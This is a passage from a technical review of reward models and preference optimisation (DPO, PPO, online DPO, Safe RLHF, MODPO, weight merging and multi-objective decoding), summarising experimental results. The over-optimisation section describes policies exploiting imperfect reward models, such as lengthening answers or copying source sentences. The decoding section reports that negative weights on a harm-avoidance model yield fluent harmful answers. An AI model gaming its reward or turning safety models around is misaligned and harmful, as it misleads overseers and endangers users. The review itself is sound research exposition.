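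Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, tested 26 published reward models on chat pairs from RM-Bench, another public benchmark. They applied ten changes to the pairs. Five altered the prompt, for example by adding typing errors or an irrelevant web link, and five altered the answers, for example by substituting synonyms, adding length or translating them. For each pair, they calculated the probability that the reward model assigned to the correct choice and tested whether it fell systematically after the change.

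Implicit scores did not always depend more on wording than explicit scores in this test. One of the two DPO models, tulu-2-dpo-13b, showed no significant loss of confidence under any of the ten changes, while 18 of the 21 explicit models lost confidence significantly when the answers were in another language. The other DPO model, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, lost confidence under all five changes to the answers, and its losses from added length and new formatting were the largest in the test.

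Two models with opposite results can't establish a rule about DPO. The test also measures confidence rather than accuracy, so a model's score can't fall much if it was already unsure about the original pairs. As in RMGAP, the models differ in their training data, and tulu-2-dpo-13b is larger than most of the explicit models that did worse.

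## Experiments on the language models each method produces

An explicit reward model that ranks answers more accurately should produce a better language model. Early comparisons of PPO with DPO couldn't isolate this effect, because they changed the form of the reward, the source of the answers and the optimiser all at once. More recent experiments change only one or two of these, and they suggest that training on fresh answers from the model matters a great deal, more than the choice of optimiser.

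### Early comparisons of PPO and DPO

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B with both methods on HH-RLHF, a dataset of comparisons between chatbot answers. With GPT-4 as the judge, the PPO model's answers won 42% of the time, the DPO model's won 30% of the time, and the rest were ties.

The gap was much wider on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. For each problem, a Code Llama model with 34 billion parameters wrote 1,000 programs, and the researchers used public tests to pick ten to run on the hidden tests. The model solved 15.2% of the problems after supervised fine-tuning and 22.4% after PPO. After DPO it solved none, and many of its programs were meaningless. But PPO's reward here came from running the programs on test cases, so the result provides no evidence about learned reward models.

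PPO also needed careful tuning. On the introductory problems in APPS, another programming benchmark, the fine-tuned model solved 38.6%, and training it with a first version of PPO lowered this to 18.0%. Xu and colleagues then normalised the training signal, enlarged the batches and let the reference model slowly follow the policy. These changes raised PPO's score by 26 points, to 44.4%, so a comparison of PPO with DPO can depend as much on tuning as on the methods.

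*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to many different datasets and evaluations, and looked at whether better reward models and different training prompts improve PPO. In this set-up, too, the source of the answers changed along with the method.

### Changing only the judge

Lin and colleagues tested whether the explicit model's advantage in ranking carries over to training. They first trained an explicit reward model and a DPO model on UltraFeedback, both starting from the chat version of Gemma-2B. They then gave the DPO model two more rounds of training on new prompts. In each round, a reward model labelled new answers and DPO trained the policy on the resulting pairs. One series of rounds used the explicit model as the judge and the other used the DPO model's implicit reward. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, corrected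 for length:

| Judge | Starting model | After plain DPO | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 5.88% | 10.09% | 13.56% | 13.86% |
| Implicit | 5.88% | 10.09% | 11.02% | 11.13% |

The two rounds added 3.8 points with the explicit judge and 1.0 point with the implicit one. Both judges were trained on the same preference pairs, and the policy was trained with the same loss in each case, so the difference comes from the judge. Both the prompts and the answers differed from those in UltraFeedback, so the result fits the ranking experiments, where the explicit model did better on unfamiliar data. However, the experiment covers only one small model and one benchmark.

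A reward model that scores higher on a test doesn't always produce a better policy. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained an explicit reward model without preference pairs. They collected 186,000 chatbot answers from real conversations and used a language model to sort the users' reactions into four levels, from rejection to clear satisfaction. They trained the reward model to predict these levels, then used it to label answers for online DPO of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They repeated the DPO training with an older reward model, ArmoRM, labelling the answers.

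ArmoRM scores 90.4% on RewardBench, compared with 86.0% for the larger of the two WildReward models. Yet the policy trained with ArmoRM averaged 60.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 62.6% for the one trained with WildReward. Other tests of the reward models did rank WildReward higher. On the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can ignore irrelevant style and length, WildReward scored 69.7% and ArmoRM 55.8%. Training tends to push a policy toward whatever its reward model overrates, so resistance to superficial cues may matter more than average accuracy. Two reward models, both explicit, aren't enough to establish this.

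### Fresh and fixed answers

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how often they updated the model that wrote the training answers. In their offline DPO runs, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote all the answers before training began. In the online runs, the current policy wrote new ones at every step. In the semi-online runs, the model writing the answers received the latest weights only every 5, 10 or 100 steps.

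Every run used the same sources of labels. On maths problems, a program checked the final answer. On everyday requests, an explicit reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored several answers, and the best and worst formed a pair. The researchers also trained models with GRPO, using the same checker and reward model. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard both measure the quality of answers to everyday requests. GPT-4 judged the AlpacaEval results below, and GPT-4o judged the Arena-Hard results.

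| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved only about half of online DPO's improvement on each of the four tests. On maths, however, updating the answer-writing model only every 100 steps gave 58.9% on Math500, as good as updating it at every step. Updating less often lets a system generate all the answers for those 100 steps in parallel, but on everyday requests the same interval made training unstable.

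Fresher answers may not explain the whole difference, because in some DPO runs the researchers also updated the reference model whenever they updated the model that generates the answers. The KL penalty then penalises distance from a more recent model, which lets the policy move further from its starting point.

Peng and colleagues also compared offline with online DPO, using WildReward as the judge in both. Offline training raised the average score on the six benchmarks from 58.1% to 58.6%, while online training raised it to 62.6%. On Arena-Hard, offline DPO lowered the score from 55.7% to 55.4%, and online DPO raised it to 63.5%. The online pairs were the best and worst of eight answers per prompt, but the offline pairs came from only four. The online pairs therefore probably differed more in quality, which may also have contributed to the higher scores.

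Fixed answers are a bigger problem for DPO when they come from other models. Xu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on SafeRLHF, a public dataset with labels for safety and helpfulness. PPO made 99.5% of the model's answers safe, but DPO only 55.4%. Fine-tuning the model on the dataset's safe answers before DPO raised this to 71.8%. They then generated answers with the fine-tuned model and used a learned reward model to label them for DPO. The safety rate was 86.7% after one round of this process and 99.9% after three.

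This repaired safety but not helpfulness. After four rounds, the DPO model had a helpfulness score of −2.96, compared with 1.69 for PPO, on a scale where zero is the level of the dataset developers' own model. DPO uses only which of two answers the reward model scores higher, while PPO also uses the size of the score. This difference may have contributed to the gap in helpfulness, but the experiment didn't test whether it did.

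In all these experiments, online DPO depended on a separate reward model or an automatic checker to label the new answers. Training with DPO's loss still gave the policy an implicit reward, but the labels did not come from that reward. The success of online DPO is therefore not evidence that an explicit reward model is unnecessary.

### The choice of optimiser

When both methods used fresh answers and the same labels, Lanchantin and colleagues found only small differences between DPO and GRPO on maths. On everyday requests, online DPO was 8 points ahead on AlpacaEval and GRPO was 4 points ahead on Arena-Hard, so neither was clearly better. On maths, neither using every pairing of a correct with an incorrect answer in the DPO loss nor adding the DPO and GRPO losses together made a substantial difference.

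Xu and colleagues found that PPO kept some of its advantage even when DPO trained on newly generated answers. In dialogue, GPT-4 preferred PPO to iterative DPO by 36% to 28%, a smaller margin than PPO's 42% to 30% over plain DPO. On the introductory APPS problems, iterative DPO solved 34.2%, less than the model had solved before this training, while PPO reached 44.4%. Test cases provided the feedback for both methods, so errors in a reward model can't explain this gap. But the training data still differed, because DPO used answers generated by the model before training, and a solution from the dataset where the model had found no correct one.

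Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared training methods in about 240 runs within a single codebase. Li trained Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The table includes SimPO, a variant of DPO that uses no reference model and averages an answer's log-probability over its tokens. The figures are accuracy on GSM8K:

| Method | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
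|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |
| GRPO | 32.5% | 58.0% | not run | not run |

At 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO beat DPO by 8.9 points, but at 0.5 billion it was slightly behind. Li suggests that the larger model produced enough correct solutions for GRPO to learn from. GRPO trained on newly generated answers and DPO on fixed pairs, so GRPO's lead at 1.5 billion could come from the data, the optimiser or both. GRPO was rewarded for correct answers, which a program can check, so the experiment doesn't test learned reward models.

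The ranking of the methods other than GRPO changed with model size. SimPO was the worst of them at the three smaller sizes and the best at 7 billion parameters, where supervised fine-tuning barely improved the model. Li didn't run GRPO above 1.5 billion parameters, so these results don't show whether it would still lead in a larger model.

The ranking changed partly because of how the models formatted their answers, since the scoring accepted only answers in a set format. This explains the odd dip at 3 billion parameters, where the untrained model gave the right answer 62.9% of the time but in the required format only 10.7% of the time. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO's answers followed the format unusually well, while supervised fine-tuning lost almost 4 points to badly formatted answers.

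The differences between methods also nearly disappeared outside the training task. On MATH, a harder set of problems, five methods at 1.5 billion parameters scored within 0.54 points of one another. Details within a method could matter more than the choice of method. At the same size, a version of GRPO that calculates its loss over whole answers rather than token by token reached only 39.6% on GSM8K, 18 points below the standard version and below DPO.

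Li also trained 20 variants of the DPO loss and found none significantly better than the original. A software fault weakens this test somewhat, because for each of 12 variants, all five supposedly independent runs ended with identical losses.

DPO, PPO and GRPO all make good answers more likely and bad ones less likely, but the second effect may play different roles across these methods. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took answers from fully trained models and calculated, at earlier points in training, whether each half of the update moved the model towards those answers. In PPO and GRPO, making bad answers less likely worked against the other half of the update. They suggest this helps the model keep exploring alternatives.

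In DPO, the effect of making rejected answers less likely depended on the prompt. On prompts like those in the training data, it had no clear tendency to push the model towards its final answers. On prompts from another dataset, it pushed the model away from its final answers early in training and towards them later. These DPO runs used fixed data, while the PPO and GRPO runs used fresh answers, so the contrast between DPO and the other two methods could again come from the data.

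### A reward model that adds no new preferences

Lanchantin et al. and Peng et al. used reward models trained on feedback that was not in the policy's training data. Swamy et al. instead trained the reward model and the policy on the same human comparisons. The equivalence theorems predict that training against such a reward model will not improve on plain DPO if the reward model and the policy can represent matching functions.

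As in their ranking experiments, they trained an offline DPO model and an explicit reward model from the same fine-tuned Pythia model, on the same human comparisons of Reddit summaries. For online DPO, the fine-tuned model generated 25 summaries of each post. The reward model ranked them, and the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked summaries became a new preference pair.

Both versions then used the DPO loss with the same settings and number of gradient steps, so only the training pairs differed. The online version sampled all its summaries in one batch before training, so it was closer to a single round of iterative DPO than to the fully online runs of Lanchantin and colleagues.

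GPT-4o compared the resulting summaries on 600 posts. Online DPO's win rate was about 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO's. When a round of online DPO started from the offline DPO model instead, it improved that model without new human feedback, and did better than a second pass of offline DPO through the human comparisons.

Poor tuning is an unlikely cause, because Swamy and colleagues spent a lot of time tuning offline DPO and obtained much better results from it than earlier studies had. They also checked whether online training merely produced summaries that GPT-4o rates highly. The extra round of online DPO still improved results on a measure that doesn't involve GPT-4o and combines fit to the preference data with closeness to the reference model.

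### Five possible explanations

Other researchers had concluded that feedback on a policy's own answers is more useful than feedback on other answers. Swamy and colleagues object that the reward model's labels add no information about what people want, and that one could in principle calculate the best policy for a reward model without sampling from the policy. Feedback on the policy's own answers could still help in practice, because a short training run may make better use of the same information when the pairs contain answers that the policy is likely to give.

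Another possibility is that offline DPO fails to keep the policy close to the reference model, because its loss constrains only the answers in the dataset. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes but doubt that it explains everything. In earlier work, adding a KL penalty to DPO did not completely close the gap with online methods. SimPO performs well on several benchmarks without a reference model, and online methods also do better on tasks where staying close to the reference model has little value.

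They add that their own offline and online runs used the same form of regularisation. This point is weaker than it appears, because the formula could have been more effective in the online runs. The online pairs came from the reference model itself, so the loss applied to answers that the model was likely to give. In the offline runs, it applied to summaries from many sources.

Online training might also be an easier optimisation problem. Additional pairs can help a search even if they contain no new information, just as filling in a few more squares makes a sudoku easier even though it already has only one solution. To test this, researchers added more posts to the online training and had the reward model label summaries of them. This nearly tripled the number of training pairs but hardly changed the win rate.

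One experiment suggests that a reward model doesn't need varied data to be useful. The human comparisons covered summaries from many different models, which might have helped reward models more than policies. To test this, the researchers built a narrower dataset in which the fine-tuned model wrote all the summaries and GPT-4o chose the better one in each pair. A round of online DPO still improved the offline DPO model.

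In the same experiment, online DPO only roughly matched offline DPO when it started from the fine-tuned model. Its clear advantage in the main experiment disappeared once the offline pairs also came from the model's own summaries, as one would expect if the source of the answers had caused much of the original gap.

The fifth explanation is that explicit reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers. Swamy and colleagues conclude that this can't be the root cause, because they found that the explicit model was already better at predicting choices on familiar data. They argue that something must first explain why a network learns more from the same pairs when trained as an explicit reward model than when trained as a policy.

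### Attempts to remove the advantage

They explain the advantage of online training with their theory of simple rewards, in which judging a summary is easier than writing one and a simple reward model narrows the search for a policy. If this is right, the advantage should disappear on tasks where judging is no easier than writing.

They first tested this by limiting summaries to two words. When summaries are this short, knowing how to judge one is almost the same as knowing how to write one. GPT-4o supplied both the training summaries and the preferences. With this limit, a round of online DPO improved the offline model's win rate by at most about one point.

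They then returned to summaries of normal length but used a more complicated reward, ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with one particular human-written summary. A perfect judge would need access to the human summary for every post, and any model with that access could simply copy it. Online DPO brought no improvement here either. A second pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so the model had not already reached its limit.

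Both results match the prediction, but they could have other explanations. A two-word summary leaves little room for any method to improve it. With ROUGE-L, the reward model was trained on only one pair of summaries for each post, which is probably too little to infer what the human summary said. Its labels for new summaries may therefore have been poor, and poor labels would make online training useless regardless of why it usually works.

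The researchers also trained on smaller and smaller parts of the human dataset, and the gap of 10 to 12 points stayed roughly constant. If their explanation is right, the gap should vanish with unlimited data, because enough comparisons would determine the right policy directly. They infer that the full dataset is still far too small for this, which is plausible, but a constant gap can't confirm it.

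The experiment with GPT-4o's labels is harder to reconcile with their account. Judging was still easier than writing there, so online DPO from the fine-tuned model should have beaten offline DPO, but the two performed equally well. The Hamiltonian-cycle test also showed that an implicit reward model can learn to judge answers it can't write, so difficulty in writing doesn't always make judging harder.

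Swamy and colleagues say only that they found less evidence against their explanation than against the others. Their results show that training against a reward model can beat plain DPO even when the reward model is trained on no additional human preferences. It is still unclear how much of this benefit comes from the simplicity of the reward and how much from training on the model's own answers. Every online pair in the main experiment also contrasted the best and worst of 25 summaries, unlike the human pairs, and none of the tests separated the effect of this contrast from the other two.

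### Over-optimisation

A policy trained for too long against an imperfect reward can keep gaining reward while its answers get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They used its labels to train a second reward model, the proxy, and then optimised against the proxy with reinforcement learning or best-of-N sampling. The gold score followed a different formula for each method, and the coefficients in both formulas changed smoothly with the size of the proxy.

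Over-optimisation also occurs with DPO, although there is no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, in models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. All three losses showed consistent signs of over-optimisation across different limits on how far the policy could move from the reference model. The implicit reward is also fitted to a limited set of comparisons and can be wrong for answers outside them.

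Xu and colleagues use a small example to show how DPO can go wrong. A reference model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each and never gives a third. The only preference pair marks answer 1 as better than answer 2. DPO's loss is at its minimum whenever the probability of answer 2 is zero, so a policy that gives answer 1 with probability 0.1 and the unseen answer 3 with probability 0.9 has the same loss as one that always gives answer 1. PPO can't produce the policy that favours answer 3, because the KL penalty would be infinite. Real language models give every possible answer some tiny probability, so in practice the penalty is finite and discourages such policies without ruling them out.

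They also trained small networks on a problem with eight prompts and eight possible answers to each. DPO raised the probability of one answer that was missing from the comparisons from 0.11 to 0.23. The explicit reward model made similar mistakes, giving high scores to some answers missing from its training data. PPO still gave these answers a low probability because its KL penalty applies to every answer the policy produces, including those outside the dataset. If the penalty is strong enough, it can therefore limit the damage from an explicit reward model's wrong scores.

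Online DPO is vulnerable to errors in the reward model that labels its answers. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained models on everyday requests, answers generally grew longer during online and semi-online training because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores. To limit this, they divided the reward by answer length when choosing which version of each model to keep.

Training on everyday requests alone also made the model worse at maths. Online DPO with the learned reward model lowered its accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%, while its scores on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard rose sharply. Exploitation of the reward model may be one cause, but the model may also have lost some mathematical ability because the training included so little maths.

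A checkable reward avoids the errors of a learned reward model, but training can still collapse. In the maths runs, the policy's choice of next token became much less varied during online and semi-online training, with both DPO and GRPO. In online DPO with a fixed reference model, answer length sometimes collapsed as well, and the reward on held-out problems fell with it. Adding a bonus for variety to the DPO loss didn't reliably solve the problem.

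## Experiments with several objectives at once

Developers often want a model to be both helpful and harmless, and the two aims can conflict. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. An answer that follows the instruction in full is more helpful, while one that refuses and mentions the legal risks is more harmless. An annotator who can give only one label has to decide how much each quality counts, and the label doesn't record that decision.

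Dai and colleagues therefore collected separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Annotators agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. Separate labels also let a developer or user choose the balance between the two later. Explicit and implicit scores can both represent several objectives, but the methods differ in how they combine the scores and how much training each new balance requires.

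### The Pareto front

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of models that no other available model dominates. Suppose a developer has five models and scores each from 0 to 10:

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | Yes |
| B | 7 | 7 | Yes |
| C | 3 | 9 | Yes |
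| D | 6 | 5 | No, B is better on both |
| E | 8 | 4 | Yes |

The usual way to choose from the front is to give each objective a weight and add up the weighted scores. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, A has the highest total, at 7.8. B has the highest total with equal weights, and C does with 0.2 on helpfulness and 0.8 on harmlessness.

No choice of weights ranks E first, although E is on the Pareto front. This matters little if the developer can mix models, because answering half of all prompts with A and half with B gives averages of 8 and 5, which dominate E. According to a theorem in *MAP*, a paper on aligning models with several human values, weighted sums of the rewards are enough to reach the entire front. But a policy with too few parameters may be unable to represent such mixtures, so weighted sums could still miss some of its best compromises.

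### Weighted rewards and safety limits

In multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF), developers fit one explicit reward model per objective and train the policy on a weighted sum:

maximise E[w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

With fixed weights on the objectives, this is ordinary two-stage RLHF. But every new set of weights needs its own training run and copy of the model, as *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) points out, and users' preferences can far outnumber the objectives.

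The weights also have meaning only relative to the scales of the reward models, since doubling every score from one model has the same effect as doubling its weight. In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) got better results from one reward model, prompted with the preference it should judge, than from a separate model for each preference. They suspect that the separate models' scores were hard to put on a common scale.

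Some requirements are not meant to be traded away at any price. *Pluralistic AI Alignment Requires Inference-Time Multi-Objective Control* distinguishes objectives that a system may trade off from constraints that should be non-negotiable. Safe RLHF uses a constraint. It has a reward model R for helpfulness and a cost model C for harmfulness, and its objective is to

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0

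where d sets how strict the limit is. A limit needs a meaningful zero, which comparisons alone cannot provide. Annotators therefore also marked each answer as safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm. If y⁺ is the more harmful answer in a pair, the cost model's loss is

loss = −log σ(C(x, y⁺) − C(x, y⁻)) − log σ(s⁺ · C(x, y⁺)) − log σ(s⁻ · C(x, y⁻))

where s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The other two push unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it. DPO's implicit reward has no comparable zero, because it leaves out β log Z(x), which varies from prompt to prompt.

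To enforce the limit, training maximises E[R] − λ(E[C] + d). The weight λ, a Lagrange multiplier, rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls once it is below.

Dai and colleagues applied this to Alpaca-7B in three rounds, each with new answers, new labels and new reward and cost models. Human annotators judged 53.08% of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. The final model's Elo rating from human comparisons was 364 points higher for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. From the second round on, they also added prompts that had broken the model's safeguards, so the gains did not come from the constraint alone.

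A narrower test compared Safe RLHF with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100, using GPT-4 as the judge. The extreme weights improved one objective but worsened the other, and the moderate weights of 1 and 2 also did worse than Safe RLHF. In theory, an unrestricted policy that is optimal under the cost limit is also optimal for some fixed weight, so Safe RLHF's advantage must come from finding a weight that the researchers didn't test or from changing the weight during training.

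The limit applies to the average cost, so many very safe answers can offset a few harmful ones. Changing the limit requires retraining the policy.

### A second objective in the DPO loss

DPO learns from one set of preference pairs, which leaves no obvious place for a second objective. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, add one through multi-objective DPO (MODPO). Suppose there are preference pairs for helpfulness, with an unknown reward r₂, and a model r₁ that already scores harmlessness. The best policy for the weighted sum satisfies the same equation as in DPO:

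w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Solving for r₂ and putting the result into the Bradley–Terry formula cancels Z(x) as before. If Δ is the log-ratio of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, the loss for a helpfulness pair is

loss = −log σ((β/w₂) · Δ − (w₁/w₂) · [r₁(x, y⁺) − r₁(x, y⁻)])

The second term inside the brackets is called the margin. MODPO is a hybrid because the trained policy is an implicit reward model for the combined objective, while the margin requires a separate score for each of the other objectives.

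Suppose both weights are 0.5 and β is 0.1, and the chosen answer is 1 point more helpful than the rejected one but 2 points less harmless. The margin is then −2, so the loss depends on 0.2Δ + 2. People prefer the chosen answer for its helpfulness 73% of the time. The average loss over these labels is lowest when 0.2Δ + 2 equals 1, which makes Δ equal to −5. The policy therefore favours the safer answer, even though most labels prefer the other one. This is correct because the chosen answer's combined reward is half a point lower. With only one label per pair, the loss has no finite minimum, just as in plain DPO, and the margin affects only the size of the gradient.

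Zhou, Liu and colleagues tested MODPO on Alpaca-7B with 10,000 pairs from BeaverTails, a dataset with separate helpfulness and harmlessness labels. They trained a model for each of six weightings of the two objectives. In the most controlled test, two existing reward models relabelled the data and scored the results. MODPO's front was at least as good as MORLHF's. MODPO generally did better on helpfulness, while MORLHF was slightly ahead on harmlessness, perhaps because a model can easily become harmless by refusing to answer. With β at 0.5, MODPO's lead was larger, but its models moved somewhat further from the reference model.

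MODPO also consistently beat two simpler extensions of DPO. One trained on both sets of pairs at once with weighted losses, and the other averaged the parameters of two DPO models. Training one model took 4.0 GPU hours with MODPO and 13.8 with MORLHF. Like MORLHF, MODPO needs a new training run for each weighting of the objectives.

In a second task, a LLaMA-7B model answered questions from a Wikipedia passage. The margin came from public explicit reward models for relevance, factual accuracy or completeness. MODPO again beat MORLHF at similar distances from the reference model. When accuracy or completeness had a high weight, the models sometimes just copied sentences from the passage, which avoids errors without producing a better answer.

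These comparisons with MORLHF change the loss and the source of the training answers as well as the form of the reward. A side experiment by Zhou, Liu and colleagues comes closer to isolating the form. In the safety task, they first took the harmlessness score in the margin from a DPO model, an implicit reward. The results were similar when they used an explicit reward model with a linear head instead. They used only automatic judges, and the training and test prompts came from the same dataset, so the experiment couldn't reveal an advantage on unfamiliar data.

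### Averaging the weights of separate models

A developer can avoid training a model for every weighting by training one per objective and combining them afterwards. Weight merging averages the models' parameters:

θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂

The merged model is the same size as each of the originals and takes no more compute to run. The original models must share an architecture and starting weights.

Jang and colleagues used merging to personalise Tulu-7B. They defined six preferences in three opposing pairs: simple or expert, concise or detailed, and friendly or unfriendly. A user picks one from each pair, which gives eight combinations. The researchers trained a model for each preference with PPO, using reward models fitted to GPT-4's choices, then merged the three models that matched each user's picks. Adding another preference requires training only one new model.

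They compared this method, Personalized Soups, with several others on 50 prompts for each of the eight combinations. The strongest rival was a single PPO model trained on all eight combinations, with the preferences written into the prompt. The table gives the average win rate against all other methods, ignoring ties:

| Method | Judged by GPT-4 | Judged by people |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized Soups | 55.2% | 55.3% |
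| One PPO model for all combinations | 52.5% | 58.7% |
| Imitation of preferred answers | 53.0% | 52.2% |
| Preferences in the prompt, no training | 51.7% | 44.7% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 43.6% | 46.7% |
| Original Tulu-7B | 44.0% | 42.4% |

Human judges chose the single PPO model over Personalized Soups in 56% of direct comparisons, but GPT-4 chose Personalized Soups in 53%. GPT-4 had also supplied the training labels, so the human result is probably more reliable. It suggests that merging loses some quality compared with training on the combinations themselves.

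Merging models is not guaranteed to produce the best policy for a weighted reward, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, prove that the best policy need not lie between the merged models. They also point out that attention layers multiply two sets of parameters together, so flipping the sign of both leaves the product unchanged. If one model has the values 1 and 1 and another has −1 and −1, both produce 1, but averaging their parameters gives 0 and 0, which produces 0. Models tuned from the same starting point are unlikely to differ this much, but smaller mismatches can still make the merged model worse.

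Several later methods change how the separate models are trained. In *Bone Soups*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that models tuned on single objectives fall short because their training ignores the competing objectives. Their method trains each model on a mixture of objectives weighted towards one, then corrects for that weighting when merging the models. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from experiments on Qwen3-4B-Base and OLMo-7B, in which merging single-objective models often caused sharp trade-offs. These experiments cover only supervised fine-tuning. *Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation* (2025) starts from DPO and trains the models so that their parameter changes overlap less.

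### Mixing next-token probabilities

Shi, Chen and colleagues leave the separate models intact and combine their probabilities while they write. Their method, multi-objective decoding (MOD), follows from the formula for the optimal policy. If each model is optimal for its own reward, with the same β and reference model, and the weights add up to 1, then

π₁(y | x)^w₁ · π₂(y | x)^w₂ ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp([w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y)]/β)

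The right-hand side is the optimal policy for the weighted reward. Multiplying the probabilities adds the models' implicit rewards, so the method needs no explicit reward model, even if training used one.

For example, suppose that the reference model gives three answers equal probability, β is 1 and the weights are equal. The answers score 2, 1.5 and 0 for helpfulness and 0, 1.5 and 2 for harmlessness:

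| Answer | Helpful model | Harmless model | Product rule | Plain average of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 57% | 8% | 27% | 33% |
| Careful | 35% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Refusal | 8% | 57% | 27% | 33% |

The product rule favours the careful answer, which does well on both objectives. A plain average of the probabilities hardly does.

This works only because the KL penalty keeps each model from putting all its probability on the answer with the highest reward. Without the penalty, the helpful model would always give the detailed answer and the harmless model would always refuse, so neither would contain information about which other answers are good compromises. Shi, Chen and colleagues prove that no rule for combining models trained without the penalty can work in every case.

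In practice MOD approximates the product rule by applying it one token at a time. Each model's next-token probabilities reflect the soft value of a prefix for its own objective, on the assumption that the rest of the answer will also serve that objective. For example, a prefix might have two equally likely endings, one scoring 2 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and the other scoring 0 and 2. With β at 1, the prefix has a soft value of 1.43 for each objective, so MOD values it at 1.43, even though both endings have a weighted reward of 1 when the objectives are weighted equally. MOD would therefore rank this prefix above one that always leads to 1.2 on both objectives. Shi, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that working token by token may reduce quality.

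"Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives" compares multi-objective decoding (MOD) with weight merging on models tuned from Llama-2-7B with PPO. With equal weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, MOD's overall reward was 12.8% higher than merging's. MOD did less well than MORLHF at balancing harmlessness and humour. In a test with DPO models for helpfulness and safety, MOD generally beat merging but was slightly behind MODPO. MORLHF and MODPO, which train a model for each weighting, had a small advantage in these cases, but MOD can change weightings without further training.

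The method can also combine models of different sizes if they share a vocabulary of tokens. Shi, Chen and colleagues mixed a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter DPO models, one tuned for safety and one for general quality:

| Model or weights (coding, safety, general) | Reasoning (BBH) | School maths (GSM) | Toxic answers | Coding (Codex) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model | 49.1 | 33 | 5 | 41.7 |
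| Safety model | 48.3 | 45.5 | 0 | 26.2 |
| General model | 49.4 | 49.5 | 1.1 | 27.4 |
| Mix: 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 55.7 | 48.5 | 0.01 | 22.0 |
| Mix: 0.75, 0.1, 0.15 | 53.0 | 44 | 0.58 | 45.1 |

The mix weighted towards coding beats the coding model on all four measures, but it is worse at maths than either of the others. The equal mix is worse at coding than all three of its components. Mixing can evidently produce both gains and losses that the components' separate scores don't predict.

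MOD also works with negative weights. In the safety test, giving helpfulness a weight of 5 and harmlessness a weight of −4 lowered the harmlessness score from −8.3 to −14.9, and the model wrote fluent, harmful answers. At the same setting, weight merging produced one repeated word. Someone who can read the token probabilities of a model tuned to avoid harm can therefore reverse their effect and use them to help produce harmful answers.

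### Setting the balance for a frozen model

MOD runs a full language model for each objective. Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *MAVIS*, replace these with small value models that guide a single frozen language model. Each value model covers one objective, and the user's weights determine how much each contributes. In general form, the frozen model's probability for a next token a after prefix s changes to

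π(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) · exp(g · [w₁V₁(s, a) + w₂V₂(s, a)])

where g is the guidance strength. New weights need no training, and a new objective needs only one more small value model.

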